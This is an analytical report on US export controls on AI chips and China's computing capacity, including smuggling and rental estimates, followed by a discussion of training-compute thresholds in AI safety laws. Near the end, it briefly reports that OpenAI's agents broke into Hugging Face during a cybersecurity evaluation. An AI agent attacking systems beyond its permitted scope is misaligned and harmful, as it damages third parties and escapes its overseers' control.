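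If a data center starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, although they haven't moved. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers must warn buyers about this requirement when they ship chips without a license.

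BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, according to Katten, but still presumes it will deny most direct sales to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of renting a Blackwell cluster abroad than of buying one.

The National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from data centers inside the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could in principle rent in Texas, if an owner there had chips available.

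### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centers that gave Chinese companies this much computing before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

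An operator in this position has to decide quickly. It may have borrowed against a long rental contract with a Chinese customer, and it would lose that income if BIS refused the license. In a shortage, it could probably find another customer, possibly at a higher rent, but the Chinese customer would have more trouble finding another 1,000 chips.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. Systems that generate new text, images, video or software don't qualify. The Chinese customer can't use the chips for anything else, so it can't recommend videos and train a chatbot on the same rented cluster, even at different times. The exporter also has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing is involved and what checks the exporter has made.

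This exception may be less secure than it looks. Katten found that the regulation exempts operators serving recommender systems, but the rule's introduction requires them to have a license after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter how the buyer will use them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach buyers that couldn't get a license. It can add countries to this list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export rules.

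Companies with a US headquarters or parent don't need the license, but their suppliers must report every transaction each month. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports include the quantity, the TPP and the end users. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company building one next door has to apply for a license. The Malaysian company's customers may find it cheaper to rent from Microsoft than to wait for the decision.

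The change took effect on publication. Shipments already on their way were exempt only if they arrived within 30 days, and orders that had not yet shipped needed a license. A Singaporean neocloud that ordered servers in January 2026 with a 52-week wait now needs a license for them, though it needed none when it signed the contract. Deliveries can stop quickly, as they did when Dell held shipments to four of these countries in late November. Nvidia and Dell lose little from such a delay while other customers are waiting for the same racks, but the neocloud still has to pay for its building and loans.

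The license requirement for advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates is older than the November rule. The July rule moved the UAE into a more favored country group but kept the requirement, except for approved users (Federal Register, 2026). BIS probably had to restate it when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, because the UAE's new group would otherwise have freed it from licensing. This explains most of the disagreement among law firms about the UAE. Holland & Knight describes a new license requirement there, with an exception for approved organizations, while WilmerHale, Katten and others list only the five countries, as does BIS's own summary.

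Approved users in the UAE include government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval for 270 days, until April 2027. After that, they must become US companies or apply to keep their approval. Approved users must still follow the end-use rules, according to Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. G42 would still need a license to rent large amounts of computing to a Chinese company.

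### Chips that Chinese companies design

A company can also avoid American accelerators by designing its own chips and paying a foreign foundry to make them. The November rule removes some of the evidence foundries could use to treat such a chip as unrestricted. BIS generally must have approved or authorized the designer if the designer or its parent is in China, certain other restricted countries or one of the five newly listed countries.

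Foundries and packaging companies also need a license to ship a restricted data-center chip to any country if the chip's designer has neither status. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt designers in Israel, who can't qualify as authorized and need individual approval. A new chip takes years to design and many months to make, so losing a place at the foundry could delay it by much longer than BIS takes to decide.

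### Was renting to Chinese companies already restricted?

BIS claims that part of the new policy was already in force. Since 2023, chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China have needed a license. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS argues that this requirement always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. It advises companies that violated the 2023 requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

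The older control, as BIS now reads it, has no minimum size. Staying below 12 million TPP is therefore not always enough:

| H100s in the foreign data center | Rented by one Chinese company | License needed under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it | License needed under the November control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 (60%) | yes | no |
| 1,000 | 400 (40%) | no | no |
| 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | yes | yes |
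| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | no | yes |

The claim about past deals is hard to reconcile with what BIS had said before. In 2009 it advised that the export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about earlier data centers "significant but contestable". The National Law Review openly mocks them. Even Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), which mostly summarizes the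 rule, says the earlier controls arguably didn't prevent remote use.

BIS can argue that the old advice was about the company that provides the service, while the 2023 control is about the company that ships the chips. An exporter that sends 10,000 accelerators to a building in Malaysia, knowing that one Chinese company has rented all of them, has arguably shipped them for that company. The argument is much weaker if the Chinese company rents only 51% of the computing, a figure that exporters seem to have had no way of knowing before November 2026.

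BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating future deals, at least for hardware sales, because it has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It also has some basis for its treatment of chips already installed, because the export rules define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's use or user. But a cloud company that takes on a new customer looks a lot like the service provider in the old advice. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without an act of Congress.

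The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, and companies have to comply in the meantime. Few exporters are likely to test the legal question by shipping without a license, since they depend on BIS for permission for other sales.

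## What the controls have done to China's computing capacity

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Aqib Zakaria made this estimate in April 2026 for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by adding up every source of chips he could find.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
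|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | company accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | indictments, press reports and a simulation |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | company reports and shipment estimates |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | tenders, known data centers and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

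Without the rented capacity, the total is about 1.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to an official Chinese speech that puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published in ChinaTalk, instead estimates how much computing Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users. It also arrives at about 2.8 million. Neither author had seen the other's number, but Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to even out.

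Lower estimates of China's computing power usually leave out some chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that puts China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%. Smuggled chips, at about 3% of the world total, and chips from smaller Chinese designers, at about 1%, would explain most of the difference.

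### Chips bought before each ban

Legal imports are the best-documented source because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls in October 2022. Over the following year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links between chips. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025.

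The H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chip suits inference better than training. China paid almost $18 billion for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the price of an actual H100. The controls had therefore made computing power for training much more expensive, even when a legal chip was available.

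### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than Zakaria's, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the smuggling of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10 to 80%. Nobody has measured this share, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate of the total smuggled is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

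The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by each dealer's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Combining the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because both rely on press investigations and share some cases, so their errors are likely to be related. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. Adding one indictment raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

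A comparison of trade records published by Epoch AI in September 2026 found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because smugglers have more reason to hide shipments in Malaysia than in China. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), whereas selling the chips is legal in China.

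The gap doesn't prove smuggling. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But the gap could also understate smuggling, because it misses chips that reached China through other countries or that nobody declared. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers like those in the largest US prosecution, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

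That prosecution began in March 2026, when the US government charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, with organizing a $2.5 billion scheme. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors allege delivery to China for only part of the total. Epoch AI puts that part at $510 million in April and May 2025, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts it at $150 million, probably because one of them transposed two digits.

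In a smaller case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. A year later, officials arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms in 2024 alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The charges have not yet been tested in court.

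The largest allegation so far has not led to a US prosecution. In November 2026 The Information reported that a network including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the report is true, Epoch AI's median estimate is probably too low, because in April Epoch AI had counted only about 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips and its model allowed for the possibility that none had reached China.

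Public records contain only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to purchases by universities and research institutions in that period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

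### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest source in Zakaria's count and the least certain. He listed foreign data centers that Chinese companies are known or believed to use, guessed a range for each, and scaled up the total to allow for those he had missed. A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle contributes the most uncertainty. His median is plausible given the size of the market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent, and his median would mean that Chinese customers rented about 11% of them.

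Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data center. That seems mistaken, since chips communicate mostly with other chips at the same site during training, so the developer's distance from them matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They include a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, connected to an agreement to supply computing to Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). At about $3.5 million each, the systems are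 probably 72-GPU racks. The order would then provide about 79,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia.

The records don't show who used the chips, or whether any hardware went to China. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports that the US government added Megaspeed and Apex to its list of companies subject to trade restrictions on November 23. Alibaba disputes the accusations against Apex, and Megaspeed previously denied breaking the law.

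### Why Chinese factories can't replace the imports

Huawei designed about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents in Zakaria's count. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That would add 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of the 23 million expected from Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the figure would be at most 6%.

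US and allied controls on chipmaking tools limit the performance of China's chips. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei's strongest 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier.

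SMIC's processor capacity is less of a problem for now. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them in the baseline forecast. China still imports a lot of chipmaking equipment. According to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion in 2025 and those from Malaysia $3.4 billion, more than double the year before. American companies remain an important source of advanced tools.

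High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish, as Epoch AI's breakdown of its 2026 production makes clear:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory instead of HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
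| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese-made HBM. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910C also depended on foreign processors, which a teardown traced to TSMC.

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly from a small base. SemiAnalysis estimates, cited by Epoch AI, put its HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the leaders, and other Chinese chip designers will compete with Huawei for it. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

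Memory would explain less of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei could get from Chinese makers in 2026, and expects that advantage to shrink to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times, because SMIC can't match TSMC's move to denser processes. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

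These limits also raise costs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Based on Bernstein's 2025 figures, a site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks costs about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. A Chinese developer that relies on Huawei therefore gets less than half as much computing power for its money, even when chips are available.

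### Why the effects take years

A ban on sales stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's computing power when its chip imports stop, and the world total triples every year. If the country makes no chips of its own, its share falls to about 3% after one year and 1% after two, although it still has every chip it started with. Its capacity shrinks only later, as chips fail and it can't replace them.

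DeepSeek is the best-known example of this delay. The Chinese developer released its V3 model in December 2024 and, according to its technical report, trained it on 2,048 H800s. The United States had banned H800 sales 14 months earlier, after Chinese customers had been able to buy them legally for a year. DeepSeek's success was good evidence against the October 2022 rule, which had allowed sales of a chip with the H100's full arithmetic rate. Many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed, but it was weak evidence about the October 2023 rule because the H800s already in China could keep working for years.

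DeepSeek's later efforts are better evidence of the tighter rules' effects. It tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It then went back to Nvidia chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. DeepSeek did not comment, and Nvidia has called such claims far-fetched.

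DeepSeek later used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, though it isn't clear which part, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but only for inference. That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the installation schedule depends on Huawei's output.

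The HBM controls are also taking effect slowly. Huawei's production is set to nearly double in the second year after the ban, largely because of the stockpile and slower memory. The HBM shortage should therefore hurt Huawei more in 2027 than it did in 2025 or 2026.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing could work much faster, because a data center can disconnect a customer without moving any chips. Chinese companies would lose around 1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of Zakaria's total, if every foreign operator stopped serving them when the grace period ends in February 2027. The actual loss should be smaller, because some operators will get licenses, small rentals fall below the threshold, and the rule apparently doesn't cover data centers inside the United States.

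### The argument over whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls point first to the gap in total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it made 2 million chips in the first year and 4 million in the second. But the controls aren't the only reason for the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

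Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a leaked investor transcript, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American developers can't get enough chips either, so black-market prices are better evidence of the controls' effect than these complaints. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and buyers would hardly pay that much if they could order the same chips legally.

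Critics reply that Chinese models are still close to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the best at these tasks among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters answer that catching up takes fewer resources than leading, because methods improve and developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which Washington has accused Chinese companies of doing. They add that total computing power determines how many experiments a country can run and how many users and agents it can serve.

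Both sides have a point, because they judge the controls by different aims. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of China for years, a lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity suggests that the controls have not achieved it. The evidence is better that the controls limit how widely Chinese companies can use their models.

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei can't make many more chips while HBM is scarce, even if it gets more orders, but those orders give Chinese companies money for research and a reason to fix Huawei's immature software. Huang's argument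 is therefore weak for 2026 to 2028 and more serious for the 2030s, when China may have much more memory and better tools.

The controls have also cost Nvidia sales in China. The company says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, and its outlook includes no revenue from data-center chips there. This costs Nvidia little during the shortage, because other customers want more chips than it can build, but the loss would matter much more if demand elsewhere fell.

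### The effect of Beijing's own restrictions

China's government also discourages purchases of American chips, so low sales alone don't show that the US controls are working. The H20 is the clearest case. A US ban stopped its sales to China from April to July 2025, but sales did not recover after the ban was lifted, in large part because Beijing then restricted imports.

The US and Chinese governments both limit sales of the H200 to China. Nvidia needs a US license and has to meet the conditions on American supply, and Beijing's policy has kept Chinese demand weak. But in 2026 Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so at least three large buyers could have ordered American chips with its approval.

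Beijing's policy can't explain the shortage of HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled as much foreign memory as they could before the ban and have smuggled it since, and Huawei redesigned one of its main chips to do without it. SMIC would presumably also buy the best lithography machines if the tool controls allowed it. Chinese customers have paid smugglers extra for Blackwell chips and rented them abroad in large numbers, which they would have little reason to do if they preferred Huawei's.

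License records could settle much of the question of whether Beijing or Washington is the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. It is Beijing if the US government has approved sales that Chinese companies never completed, and Washington if ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have orders waiting for US approval.

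## Legal thresholds set in training computation

Several AI safety laws, unlike export controls, depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and brings more scrutiny to anyone above it. Lawmakers choose an amount of training FLOP, each developer adds up its own total, and legal duties apply above that amount.

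### The lines at the end of 2026

| Law | Line | Revenue test for the heavier duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million a year | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | over $500 million a year | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

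The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its 10^25 threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* don't affect the threshold.

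In California, every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

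The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq. A 2026 amendment replaced this cost test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration later set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations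 On Frontier AI Systems*). In July 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills on advanced AI, one covering transparency and outside evaluation and the other the ability to shut systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*).

### Counting the operations

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate their total. The hardware-based approach is the chip-count formula used in the earlier examples. The architecture-based approach starts from the model's design and the amount of data. For an ordinary language model, a standard approximation is:

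training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. Estimating computation from parameters and tokens doesn't require measuring utilization, but the estimate needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, where the model also uses computation to produce the answers it learns from.

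California counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Davis Polk describes the same rule for New York. Both states count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. But they count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while the TPP limits in the export rules adjust for the number of bits. Reaching the threshold therefore costs about half as much when training in 8-bit numbers.

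California's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, according to the California Department of Technology. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer, because the original developer's computation does not count as the startup's.

The EU makes a company responsible for a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A third of Grok 4's total would cost about $320 million at October 2026 rents. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May. That much computation would cost about $6.4 million. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is then a third of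 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $64,000, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The rule is therefore much stricter for companies that modify the largest models when the developers keep their training computation secret.

### What it costs to cross a line

At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026, that run costs about $190 million. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million. A developer that uses its own chips would spend about $90 million on the larger run, counting the amortized cost of the chips and electricity.

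The cost of a fixed amount of computation halves about every 1.7 years if price-performance improves by 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's trend. The table applies this trend to the October rental price. Its last column shows how high a threshold would have to be to keep the cost of crossing it at $190 million.

| Late in | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Line that costs $190 million |
|---|---|---|---|
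| 2026 | $19 million | $190 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $13 million | $129 million | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $9 million | $87 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $6 million | $58 million | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $4 million | $39 million | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| 2031 | $2.6 million | $26 million | 7.3 × 10^26 |

The cost could fall more slowly, as the rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests. If price-performance improved by only 25% a year, 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $63 million in 2031.

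If final runs take about a tenth of a developer's R&D computing budget, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a $190 million run requires a budget of about $2 billion, which only a few companies can afford. By 2031, the same run would require a budget of about $270 million, which a well-funded startup or a large company outside the technology industry could afford.

In the three American states, the revenue test would still exempt many of these newcomers from the heavier duties. The EU has no such test, and by 2031 training a model that reaches its threshold would cost less than many companies spend on ordinary software projects. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the EU will have to supervise many developers that are far from the frontier.

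### How many models are above the lines?

Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling each year between those dates. The EU threshold covers more models because it is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Of the five models in the earlier table of training costs, only Grok 4 is above 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B are also above 10^25.

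Developers' secrecy makes even the current count uncertain. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed. Nobody outside the company has published a check of these figures, which make Anthropic's engineering look good. If they are right, forecasts based on outside estimates probably count some models as crossing a threshold too early.

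### Capable models below the line

McCandlish's statement is also evidence that the American threshold excludes some models it should cover. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold, so even one of the best models in the world can be exempt from the law's requirements if its developer trained it efficiently enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that a mistake. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers stolen model weights, injuries, catastrophic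 harm and models that deceive their own developers, so lowering the threshold might not have been enough to make the break-in reportable.

Developers can build a capable model with less training computation in several ways, of which better algorithms are the most general. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training computation. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 will take about 3 × 10^24 in 2031, below both legal thresholds. With cheaper chips as well, the cost of training a model to that ability would fall from $190 million to less than $1 million.

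*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if each further increase in computation improves a model less, the advantage of very large models shrinks and developers with small budgets come close to the frontier. A threshold would then separate models by cost but not by danger. The argument depends on returns continuing to diminish, which a new training method could change.

Post-training is the work done on a model after it has learned to predict its data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that the industry limit pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of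 an Epoch AI index:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. The legal thresholds are less prone to this problem because they also count the computation used in reinforcement learning. They can still miss a model whose reinforcement learning produces a large gain in capability from a modest amount of computation.

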